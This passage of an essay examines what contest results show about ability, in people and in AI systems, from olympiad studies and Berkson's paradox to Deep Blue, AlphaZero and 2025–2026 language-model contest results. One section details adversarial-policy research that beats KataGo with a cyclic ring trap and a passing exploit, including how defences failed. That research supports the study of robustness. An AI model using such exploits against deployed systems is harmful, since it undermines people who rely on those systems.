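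Few kinds of learning give feedback as quick and clear as contest training. A student can attempt an old olympiad problem and read the official solution the same day, but a manager who turns down a job applicant will almost never find out how good that person would have been. Because of this difference in feedback, the same person can have excellent intuition about olympiad problems and poor intuition about hiring.

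### What a human win signals

A contest win can be good evidence of general ability even if preparing for the contest did nothing to develop that ability. An employer could reasonably guess that a national spelling champion probably has a good memory, whether or not learning spellings improves memory, as long as spelling and memory are correlated across people.

Chess skill correlates modestly with cognitive ability. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found an average correlation of 0.24 between the two. Squaring that figure shows that about 6% of the variation in chess skill is associated with variation in cognitive ability. For fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, the correlation was 0.32 in young players and 0.11 in adults, and 0.32 in unranked players and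 0.14 in ranked ones.

One explanation for the lower figures is that, with enough practice, players rely more on stored patterns and less on raw ability. Another is that ranked players are a select group. If nearly all of them are clever, differences in cleverness can't explain much about who wins, just as height explains little about who scores most on a team of very tall basketball players.

Strong chess players can still differ a lot from other people. Campitelli and colleagues compared 25 Argentine players, most of them masters or grandmasters, with 25 psychology students. On the Tower of London, a puzzle that requires planning a sequence of moves with coloured balls, the players solved 98% of the problems and the students 72%. On a test made of questions with a tempting wrong answer, the players scored 69% and the students 25%. Most studies of chess and intelligence find much smaller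 gaps. Campitelli and colleagues chose these tests because, like chess, they require looking ahead and resisting the first idea that comes to mind, so near transfer could explain the results. It could equally well be that careful planners are more likely to become masters, and the study can't separate the two explanations. An earlier study that limited thinking time found no advantage for chess players on the same puzzle.

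The most impressive evidence that contest results predict later achievement comes from mathematics. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people whose last International Mathematical Olympiad was between 1981 and 2000. The olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each. Among people from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.3% more citations later, and with a one-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics. Points on the harder problems were more predictive than points on the easier ones. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, perhaps the most famous prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten leading departments, although so few people win it that the exact ratio is unreliable.

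It isn't obvious that olympiad performance should correlate with success in research. As Agarwal and Gaule point out, olympiad problems are known to have solutions, and contestants have a few hours with no books or colleagues. Researchers also have to invent concepts and decide what is worth proving. Everyone in the study was already among the best young mathematicians in their country, which should have weakened the correlation, as it seems to in chess. The correlation held anyway, which suggests that the olympiad measures something required for research.

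Medals themselves don't seem to help contestants go further in their careers. Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants who narrowly reached the score for a medal with those who narrowly missed it. The two groups are almost equally good, so if medals helped, those who reached the score should have gone further. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) reports that a higher medal made no detectable difference to the chance of a doctorate. But this doesn't separate natural talent from years of training, and Agarwal and Gaule deliberately use "talent" to cover both.

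Opportunity also matters. Contestants from low-income countries later published 34% less than contestants from high-income countries with the same olympiad score. Only about 22% of contestants took a doctorate in mathematics, so the study doesn't measure how well most of them did in their work.

The later study shows how much the choice of contest matters. About one in 56 gold medallists at the mathematics olympiad won a major science prize, compared with one in 862 graduates of Caltech, the most successful of the ten universities in the comparison. Mathematics contestants also won 11 prizes outside mathematics. Yet Agarwal and colleagues found only one prizewinner who had competed in the chemistry olympiad and none who had competed in the biology olympiad, although both are also demanding international contests with medals and rigorous selection. Nobody is sure why these two contests are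 so much weaker predictors of prizes, which is a good reason not to treat all olympiad wins as the same kind of evidence.

### Peter Norvig's remark and selection effects

Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, described in a talk how he had used machine learning to study the company's hiring. He said he was surprised that winning programming contests was "actually a negative factor for performing well on the job", a remark programmers have repeated ever since. According to *programming competitions work performance*, a blog post about the talk, he suggested that contest winners were used to producing solutions fast, while the job favoured people who worked slowly and made sure things were right.

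Norvig later withdrew the claim. He wrote that the correlation had been present in a small initial data set and went away once Google gathered more data. He added that when people collect data on many rare events, some will show a spurious correlation, and it is easy to make up a story about it.

The measure was also cruder than the remark implied. The study recorded whether an employee had taken part in programming contests, not whether they had done well, according to *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (Furrow, 2017) by Bartholomew Furrow, a former engineering lead of Google's programming contest. The winner of a major international event got the same label as someone who had lost at a regional one.

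But suppose the correlation had been real. It still wouldn't have shown that contest winners make worse programmers, because Google could study only the people it had hired. Imagine 100 applicants for programming jobs:

| | Would be good at the job | Would not be good at the job |
|---|---|---|
| Contest winners | 30 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 20 | 30 |

Among the applicants, winning a contest is a good sign, since 60% of the winners would do the job well, compared with 40% of the others. Suppose the firm is so impressed by contests that it hires all 50 winners, but interviews everyone else carefully and hires only the 20 who would be good. Inside the firm, 60% of the contest winners are good at their jobs, compared with all of the others. Anyone who studied only the employees would find that winning a contest was a bad sign, and might invent an explanation, such as that winners rush their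 work.

Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. *Berksons paradox* (2015) imagines a university that gives applicants a contest score and a job score, each out of 100, and admits those whose total is at least 150. An applicant who scores 60 for contests needs at least 90 for jobs, while one who scores 100 for contests needs only 50. Even if the two scores are uncorrelated among applicants, they will be negatively correlated among the students admitted. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) simulates hiring with a slight positive correlation between contest skill and real ability. In the simulation, the correlation stays positive among employees if the firm hires perfectly but turns negative if the firm gives contests too much weight.

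Google may well have done that. Furrow, who had a physics degree, no experience and a good contest result, recalls getting an internship after one telephone interview. Another of Norvig's observations probably has a similar cause. *Interviewing* (2010) quotes an interview in which he said that one of the best predictors of success at Google was having received the worst possible score from one of the interviewers. A candidate with such a score would normally have been rejected, so those who were hired must have greatly impressed somebody else.

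### From people to machines

Selection effects apply to AI at least as strongly. The public mostly hears about the contests developers chose to enter and the results they chose to announce. If a company tries its system on ten contests and publicises only the two it won, those wins are real but make the system look better than all ten results would.

Thorndike and Woodworth's theory is also a sensible starting point for machines, but nobody can easily list what a language model's tasks have in common. A model trained on contest problems has usually trained on a huge amount of other text too, so it may do well in an unrelated field without any transfer from the contest. Developers can separate the two effects, as psychologists can't, by training one copy of a model on contest problems and an identical copy on something else for just as long, then comparing them on unrelated work. The second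 copy serves as the active control group that most of the chess studies lacked, and the training can last for the machine equivalent of ten years.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply only partly to machines. Like people, machines learn best from prompt, accurate feedback, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems provides plenty of it. But Kahneman and Klein accepted that where regularities are weak, simple statistical formulas often beat experts, because a formula can pick up a faint pattern and apply it consistently. A machine might therefore learn to do well where human experience is nearly worthless, but only if it has good records of past outcomes.

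The argument about chunks doesn't apply to AI, because it depends on people being able to hold only a few items in mind, and a computer can store a random chessboard as easily as a real one. The experimental method is still useful, because testers can change a problem so that familiar patterns no longer help and see how much of the skill remains.

What a win shows depends on how much practice and how many attempts it took. A student who solves an unfamiliar olympiad problem has seen perhaps a few thousand problems, so the solution suggests an ability to learn a lot from a little. That inference fails for a system with vastly more practice. AlphaCode, an early contest-programming system from DeepMind, had trained on tens of thousands of contest problems and millions of solutions, as Aaronson notes in *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*. It generated about a million candidate programs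 for each problem, discarded most of them by running them on the examples in the problem statement, and solved roughly a third of the problems. A person writing one program a minute without sleep would need almost two years to produce that many. Today's systems are far stronger, and a correct program is correct regardless of how many failures came before it. But this method requires a quick way to test candidates, which isn't available for a task like choosing between a thousand business plans.

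General ability is what people most readily infer from a medal, and that inference is the least safe to extend from humans to AI systems. Olympiad scores predict research careers because, among humans, the traits that help with one tend to help with the other. Researchers have to test AI systems directly to find out whether systems that score higher on one test also tend to score higher on others.

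Contests also leave out abilities that people take for granted in a human winner. An employer who hires a medallist assumes that she can remember yesterday's meeting, work out what a vague email means, and notice when a colleague is joking. An olympiad doesn't need to test these abilities, because almost anyone who could win a medal has them. An AI system may or may not have each of them. The comparison can also lead people to underestimate the system, which may be able to draft a contract in Portuguese or explain a blood test, though no one would expect either of a teenager with a medal in mathematics.

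## The record of game-playing programs from Deep Blue to StarCraft

Computer programs beat human champions at games long before language models entered any olympiad, so there has been time to see what became of them. Their makers usually hoped that winning would lead to something more useful. This section describes what each program won, under what restrictions, how it worked, and what use it or its method later had outside the game.

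### Chess as a route to general intelligence

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He admitted that the problem was perhaps of no practical importance, but hoped that solving it would act as a "wedge" for more significant ones. He listed eight, including routing telephone calls, translating between languages, orchestrating a melody and making strategic decisions in simplified military operations.

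Shannon liked chess partly because its moves and goal are sharply defined, which is much of what Simon later meant by a well-structured problem. He also liked it because people generally believed that good chess required thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking.

Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, quotes Herbert Simon as saying that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, but it took forty years.

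Simon's hope resembled the inference people draw from an olympiad medal and had the same weakness. A machine doesn't have to choose its moves as people do, and Shannon had already described another way.

His program would look at every legal move, every reply, every reply to that, and so on for a few moves. It would then score each position it reached with a formula. The main part of Shannon's example amounts to

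$$f = \sum_i w_i\,(n_i - m_i),$$

where $n_i$ and $m_i$ are the numbers of White's and Black's pieces of type $i$, and $w_i$ is what that type is worth: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen and 200 for the king. Smaller terms took off half a point for each badly placed pawn and added a little for having more legal moves. The program works backwards from these scores, assuming that Black always picks the reply that is worst for White. If White has three moves, and the worst outcomes after them score +1, −7 and −6, White should play the first. Programmers call this minimax. The program has to stop after a few moves because a whole game has around $10^{120}$ possible continuations. Shannon calculated that a machine checking a million of them a second would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move.

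### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in a six-game match played under normal rules and standard tournament time limits. Kasparov had won the previous year's match 4–2. The two sides had not prepared on equal terms. IBM's engineers had Kasparov's whole career to study, but he had no games by the new version. The engineers also hired grandmasters as advisers and developed methods to disguise the computer's strategy, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*.

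Deep Blue was basically a minimax program, with a far better scoring formula than Shannon's and enough hardware to evaluate 200 million positions a second. After the match, IBM retired it to a museum. IBM reports that Deep Blue's architecture was later used to help with financial modelling, data mining and drug research. This is plausible, but IBM is describing its own product and gives no figures. In any case, the useful part was a way of running many calculations in parallel, which has little to do with chess knowledge.

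Some AI researchers thought the contest had done damage. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is cheap and breeds quickly. The AI pioneer John McCarthy wrote in *AI as Sport* (Science, 1997) that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had bred their flies for racing. He wrote that there would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

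McCarthy thought computer chess had lost something by neglecting specific methods that people use. Human players consider only the promising moves, reject a move because a similar one failed in a similar position, and think about the two sides of the board separately before combining them. Early programs used the first method and one Soviet program used the second, but programmers dropped both because examining everything on a faster computer won more games. He asked readers to imagine chess on a board 8 squares by 32. People would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but the programs of 1997 would have too many moves to search deeply. He wanted tournaments with strict limits on computing, so that the winner would need better ideas.

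Ensmenger agrees that computer chess produced little fundamental theory, and adds that as computers got better at the game, "increasingly no one much cared". The contest rewarded any method that won games, and the winning methods turned out to be of limited use elsewhere.

Doubts about what Deep Blue's win shows can be taken too far. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, recalls telling an AI class in 1996 that computers would not be able to challenge the best chess players for many years. After he and others were proved wrong, he noticed a rush to explain that the victory had no bearing on AI. Others responded by looking for a harder game. One paper in AAAI's *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997), a collection from a workshop held that year, is titled "Chess Isn't Tough Enough".

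### Watson

IBM's next famous contestant was Watson, which played *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz with clues full of puns and indirect hints. In February 2011 it beat two of the show's greatest champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, with $77,147 to their $24,000 and $21,600. Watson received each clue as text, and the producers left out clues that used pictures or sound. It could also press the buzzer very quickly and consistently, which matters a lot when all three contestants know the answer.

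Watson searched a large store of documents for possible answers, then used many separate programs to score the evidence for each one. It combined the scores using weights learned from old *Jeopardy!* questions, and pressed the buzzer if its confidence in the best answer was high enough. In the final round, the category was US cities and Watson answered "Toronto". It had very low confidence in that answer, but the rules required one.

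IBM adapted Watson, unlike Deep Blue, for use in several industries, most prominently medicine. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson system to advise doctors on treatment, according to University of Texas auditors, and shelved it in 2016 without putting it into routine use. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents about a different product, Watson for Oncology. According to the documents, the system had made "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations, and doctors had trained it on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records. IBM sold much of its health business in 2022.

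The contrast between the quiz and the hospital closely fits Simon's list. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one short answer that somebody already knows, and thousands of old clues were available for practice. A cancer patient's notes may be incomplete, specialists may disagree about the best treatment, and it can take years to find out whether a treatment worked.

But these projects are weak evidence that the technology could never have done the job. The auditors examined purchasing and gave no opinion on how well the system worked, and MD Anderson had changed its medical records software partway through. A better-run project might have had better results. The *Jeopardy!* win had not revealed any of these difficulties, but it helped IBM sell the product.

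### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and capture a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Go has far more legal moves than chess, and writing a formula for who is ahead is hard. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one. The match used normal rules and gave each player two hours to think, plus short extensions. In the game Lee won, he played an unexpected move and AlphaGo responded with several bad ones.

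AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, used no human games. It needed only the rules and a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. The network takes in a position and produces two outputs. The policy is a probability for each possible move, and the value is an estimate of who will win. Both are worthless at first, and they improve through a cycle:

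1. To choose a move, AlphaZero runs several hundred imaginary lines of play from the current position. Each run is called a visit. At every position $s$ along the way, it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $Q$ is how well the move has turned out so far, $P$ is the policy's probability for it, $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count earlier visits to the position and to the move, and $c$ sets how adventurous the search is. The second term is large for moves that look promising but have had little attention.

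2. When a line reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates who will win from there. AlphaZero uses that estimate to update $Q$ for every move along the line.
3. After the last visit, AlphaZero plays one of the moves it visited most. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
4. It then adjusts the network so that the policy moves closer to the search's choices and the value moves closer to the actual result.

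The search usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone, so the network improves by copying the search. A better network makes the next search better. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes the same procedure in KataGo, a strong Go program that anyone can download.

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, with a separately trained network for each. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, the leading conventional program, it won 155 and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million or so. McCarthy would have approved, since AlphaZero concentrated on promising moves as people do. He had also believed that a Go program would have to divide the board into regions, but nobody had programmed AlphaZero to do that. Kasparov saw AlphaZero as a sign that chess was still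 useful for studying cognition, even though a phone app could by then be stronger than Deep Blue.

### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

Video games are a step closer to ordinary work, because players can't see everything and have to act continuously. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019. Both sides were limited to 17 of the game's more than one hundred characters, and OpenAI had excluded some abilities that let one player control several units. The system received the state of the game as data, so it didn't have to read a screen.

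OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for a few days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. 29 teams accounted for its 42 losses, so some teams beat it more than once.

Like AlphaZero, OpenAI Five learned from self-play, but it didn't use tree search. Over ten months it played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2. The publisher kept changing the game during that time, and OpenAI's engineers enlarged and altered the network to fit each new version so that they wouldn't have to restart training. The program needed these modifications and more training to keep its skill as the game changed.

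In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft 2 players 5–0 each, on a single map and with one of the game's three races. It could also see all of the visible map at once, while a human has to move a camera around. In an exhibition game, one of the same professionals beat a version that had to use the camera. The final version, in 2019, used the camera, had a limit on how fast it could act, and played all three races anonymously against the public. It ranked above 99.8% of active players, which is excellent but less than the ten straight wins over professionals had suggested.

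StarCraft 2 players face choices a little like those in rock, paper, scissors, so a program that plays only itself may keep cycling through the same strategies. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar in a "league" that included exploiters, opponents trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents.

Neither OpenAI Five nor AlphaStar was used for other work, though OpenAI used the same training code to teach a robot hand to turn a block in its fingers. The learning algorithm in that code, proximal policy optimisation, later helped to train early chatbots from human ratings. AlphaStar's league training has had less obvious use outside games.

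### The player and the method

Trained game-playing programs have been put to very different uses from the methods that trained them. AlphaZero's chess network can't play Go, let alone do work outside games. Some programs have been useful for teaching their own games, and many Go professionals study with KataGo. Watson is the main case of a company applying the winning system itself to a different profession, and the attempt went badly.

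In 2022 DeepMind applied AlphaZero's method beyond board games, to look for faster ways to multiply grids of numbers, a calculation that computers perform constantly. The researchers turned the search into a game for one player. Their program, AlphaTensor, starts with a three-dimensional block of numbers that represents the calculation, and each move subtracts a simple block that stands for one multiplication. The goal is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. For two four-by-four grids, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, AlphaTensor found a way that takes 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for the previous best.

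A year later AlphaDev played a similar game with a computer's most basic instructions and found faster ways to sort short lists, which went into a widely used programming library. AlphaProof treated theorem proving as a game in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and helped earn a silver-medal score at the 2024 mathematics olympiad.

In all of these, people had defined the moves and chosen a score that a computer could calculate exactly, as a contest setter would. AlphaGo's win was therefore good evidence that its method would succeed on other problems that someone could turn into a game that a program could easily practice many times, but poor evidence about the rest. That is less than Shannon hoped for from chess, but it has still been very valuable, because more problems can be turned into games than most people would have guessed in 2016.

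### How a weak strategy beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested whether KataGo's strength at Go made it reliable at Go by training a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary could make only legal moves, and it could query KataGo's network to predict replies but couldn't see the network's internals. It trained against fixed versions of KataGo, starting with early, weak ones and moving up to stronger ones, and learned only from its own moves.

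A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this by getting KataGo to pass while behind under the computer scoring rules. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way, but only against KataGo without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

Another adversary, trained against the repaired version, lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo using 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which would take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

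The adversary is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it easily. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and its estimate often fell only one move before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

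The most likely explanation, though nobody has proved it, is that KataGo had trained against copies of itself, and copies that misjudge rings don't set traps with them. KataGo's developer suspected its type of network, which builds up its analysis of the board from small neighbourhoods and might lose track of a large ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that idea by training a strong Go program that used a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program was vulnerable to the same trick.

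They also tested two kinds of extra training. KataGo's developer had added practice games that started from ring positions, and Tseng and colleagues separately put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack and KataGo learned to defend. Each defence worked well against the adversaries KataGo had already met. The researchers then trained adversaries against the defended programs:

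| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| More such practice, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of these attacks were new versions of the ring. A human who has learned to avoid one version can avoid the others about as easily, but KataGo couldn't. Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't capture one in return, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits.

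The defences made attacks harder. Against the program that had been through nine rounds, one adversary trained from an early starting point won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The adversary used less than 5% of the computing that went into the defended program, so an attacker with more computing might have done better.

These results are a serious problem for anyone who infers robustness from strength. A player's rating summarises average results against the opponents it usually meets. Ratings also depend on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. That assumption fails here, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats every professional, and almost any amateur beats the adversary. No number of wins against professionals would have revealed KataGo's weakness, because the professionals were trying to play good Go.

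Shannon noticed a related mistake in an 1836 essay by Edgar Allan Poe. Poe argued that a famous chess-playing automaton must have a person hidden inside because it sometimes lost, and a real machine would always win. There was a person inside, but Poe's reasoning was wrong, because a machine that always wins is much harder to build than one that usually wins.

How much this weakness matters depends on the opponents. People used KataGo for about three years before anyone exploited the ring, so it was reliable enough for players who weren't looking for a weakness. A program that guards a bank's network faces attackers who are looking for one and may have a copy to practise on. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs could be unusually fragile, but Go should have been a favourable case for robustness, because its programs are far above human level and an attacker can only place stones.

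### Twelve games in 2026

Language models make it harder to separate the player from the method used to build it. DeepMind's engineers had to train a new network for every game, whereas a general-purpose model can read the rules of an unfamiliar game and write a program to play it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*. They used games from an annual contest held by students at Tsinghua University in Beijing, in which entrants write programs to play a newly invented game. The researchers collected 12 of these games and 1,920 programs, almost all of them written by people for the original contests.

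Seven combinations of model and harness attempted the task. Each agent received the rules, a sample program and a leaderboard. It could play 128 test matches against opponents of its choice, watch detailed replays, and measure its program against all the human-written programs 16 times. The models didn't change during the work, so all of the improvement was in the programs they wrote.

The best combination, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with its Claude Code harness, came first in six of the twelve games. In the other six it came 2nd, 5th, 5th, 6th, 10th and 15th, and no other agent came first. This is a much broader achievement than AlphaZero's three games, and it took no game-specific training.

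The model GLM-5.3, one of the weaker agents, started in 41st place in *Dorado*, a game about mining gold and recruiting heroes. It worked out from replays that sending several heroes to one mine produced no extra gold, so it spread them out. Then it stopped upgrading every hero and concentrated on two, which took it from 14th to 3rd. Some of its other ideas failed badly, including one that dropped it to 46th, but it kept its best version and eventually reached 2nd.

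The agents did worse in games with more complicated rules. Yang and colleagues rewrote all of the rules in one formal language and counted the parts of each description. An agent came first in five of the six games with the shortest descriptions but in only one of the six with the longest. This suggests that complicated rules are harder for the agents, but the games with longer rules also had more human-written programs to beat, which made it harder to come first. They had between 170 and 323 each, compared with between 44 and 141 for the simpler games. Rule length is also not the same as difficulty. By the same count, Go has shorter rules than any of the 12 games.

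More practice helped only a little. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 three times as many matches in four of the games where it had done badly. It improved from 26th to 19th in one and from 9th to 6th in another, and its best result in the other two didn't change.

The quality of the feedback seemed to matter more. In three games, the researchers compared detailed replays with reports of only whether each test match was won. With only the win reports, GLM-5.3 fell from 1st to 11th in one game, from 9th to 22nd in another and from 15th to 23rd in the third.

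The agents also tuned their programs against the same fixed opponents used for the final ranking. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the results therefore don't measure performance against unseen opponents. The KataGo result is a reason to test these programs against someone who has studied them for weaknesses.

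## General-purpose models in contests since 2025, and what followed in mathematics

AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. Most systems that have won contests since 2025 are versions of general-purpose language models that companies also sell for writing, coding and answering questions.

### Results and conditions of entry

The table gives the main results outside hacking. "Mathematics olympiad" and "informatics olympiad" refer to the international contests for school students, and "collegiate finals" refers to the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, for university teams.

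| Contest | Result | Entry | Who graded | Harness and computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics olympiad 2025 | Google DeepMind: 35 of 42 | Official | Olympiad coordinators | Explored several solutions in parallel |
| Mathematics olympiad 2025 | OpenAI: 35 of 42 | None: OpenAI ran the test itself | Three former medallists, for OpenAI | No tools or internet |
| Informatics olympiad 2025 | OpenAI: sixth, against 330 people | Loosely organised AI event | Automatic scoring | No special training for the contest |
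| Collegiate finals 2025 | OpenAI: 12 of 12 | Alongside the teams, same five hours | Official judge | Two models proposed programs, one chose |
| Collegiate finals 2025 | Google DeepMind: 10 of 12 | Remote, guided by the organisers | Official judge | Several agents wrote, ran and revised code |
| AtCoder 2025, optimisation | OpenAI: second | Exhibition match | Automatic scoring | Ten hours unattended |
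| AtCoder 2026, optimisation | OpenAI: first | Exhibition match | Automatic scoring | Little known |
| AtCoder 2026, algorithm | OpenAI: first, 5 of 5 | Exhibition match | Automatic judge | Small harness, no internet |
| Mathematics olympiad 2026 | Huawei and Xiaohongshu: 42 of 42 each | Official | Olympiad organisers | No human intervention allowed |
| Metaculus Cup, September 2026 | AI systems: first and second | Open to people and machines | Events, as they happened | Little known |

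Google and OpenAI both scored 35, but only Google entered the olympiad, as Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, say that the coordinators graded Google's proofs by the same criteria as students' proofs. One coordinator was less sure. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate scripts on the spot. Coordinators normally follow a confidential marking scheme, hear from the team leaders and compare their marks with one another. Both companies published their proofs, though, and readers found the solutions complete, so the doubt is more about how the proofs were graded than about the mathematics.

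The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisers couldn't validate how much computing the models used or whether anyone had helped them, according to *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, an essay by the mathematician Emily Riehl in Scientific American. Her fellow mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that such details can matter a lot, since a team of students would do far better if they had days instead of hours, worked on each problem together, handed in only their best solution, and could quietly withdraw if they had none.

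Tao's warning is a good reason not to rank one company's model above another on these results, but a weaker reason to doubt that the models are good at olympiad problems, because most teenagers would still score close to zero with all of that help. The next year's results also made the details less important. In July 2025, five publicly available models failed to produce one completely correct solution between them. GMA's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that in 2026 an investor, Deedy Das, gave the new problems to four models himself and all four got full marks, as did only seven of the 666 human contestants.

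Results in informatics improved about as fast. OpenAI's system beat 49% of the contestants in 2024 and 98% in 2025. The olympiad's committee was still unhappy with the arrangements, and minutes from IOI (2026) record a plan to run the next AI competition in "a more proper and formal way".

Forecasting is the least puzzle-like contest in the table, because nobody knows the answers when the entrants submit their forecasts. No AI had won the Metaculus Cup before, according to Agence France-Presse's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In a separate comparison, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* found a statistical tie between a team of the ten best forecasting programs and ten professional forecasters. The professionals' lead had shrunk from 20 points per question in spring 2025 to 0.26. But the entrants received questions that already had a closing date and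 a rule for deciding the answer. Writing such questions is much of the work when a company wants to know whether to worry about a rival.

### Training on checkable answers

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, developers give the model a problem and have it write a number of attempts, say 16. A program marks each attempt 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common version of the method, each attempt then gets a weight

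$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r},$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's mark and $\bar{r}$ is the average mark of the group. Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely in future and attempts with negative weights less likely. If four of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt has a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing.

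The model needs many problems that it can solve sometimes but not always. Old contests are an excellent source because their problems come with answers and range from easy to nearly impossible. Nobody has to show the model how to reach an answer, and it can learn methods that its developers never thought of.

The same checking helps again during the contest. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

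$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. A successful attempt is also useful only if something can distinguish it from the failures.

At the collegiate programming finals, AI systems could check their programs by running tests and by submitting them to the official judge. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes several agents that each proposed a solution, ran it on tests, and revised it based on all the agents' attempts. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5 produced correct programs for 11 of the 12 problems.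 An experimental model chose which programs to submit and solved the last problem itself, on the ninth submission.

No judge checks proofs during the mathematics olympiad exam, so the model has to decide for itself whether a proof is finished. OpenAI's model submitted nothing for the sixth problem in 2025, and its developers said it had recognised that it had no correct solution. This may be more informative about autonomy than the five problems it solved, because most work also has no judge to check it.

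AlphaZero also learned by trial and error, but it started from scratch and could take only the positions of one game as input. A language model starts with some knowledge of nearly everything people write about, and training on contest problems adjusts that same model. This is why one company's models could reach gold-medal level in mathematics and in two programming contests within about three months.

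The Google model that took the olympiad was a little more specialised. Luong and Lockhart say it had extra training on theorem proving, access to a collection of good solutions, and some general hints on how to approach olympiad problems. Luong told Axios it was very close to the main Gemini model. Human contestants also get hints and old solutions, usually for years.

Training of this kind should favour verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly, because the formula needs the result of a check. It is less clear how strongly it favours them. An olympiad proof is several pages of prose, and OpenAI's researchers said they had to go beyond clear-cut rewards to train for it. If so, developers can already train on some work that only experts can assess. But experts usually agree before long on whether a proof is right, which is often not the case with a business plan.

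Lin and Cheng go much further, writing that the contest requires the same skills as designing drugs or microchips. Their best example is a problem that none of the 139 university teams solved, about sending liquid through a network of ducts to fill a set of reservoirs as fast as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or anywhere in between, so there are infinitely many possible settings. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority, found the best settings for any given priorities, and then searched for the priorities that made the flow most constrained. A theorem from game theory guarantees that this method gives the right answer. The solution is elegant, and chip designers do face similar problems, but they also have to deal with components that don't work perfectly and customers who may want a different problem solved.

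### The AtCoder finals

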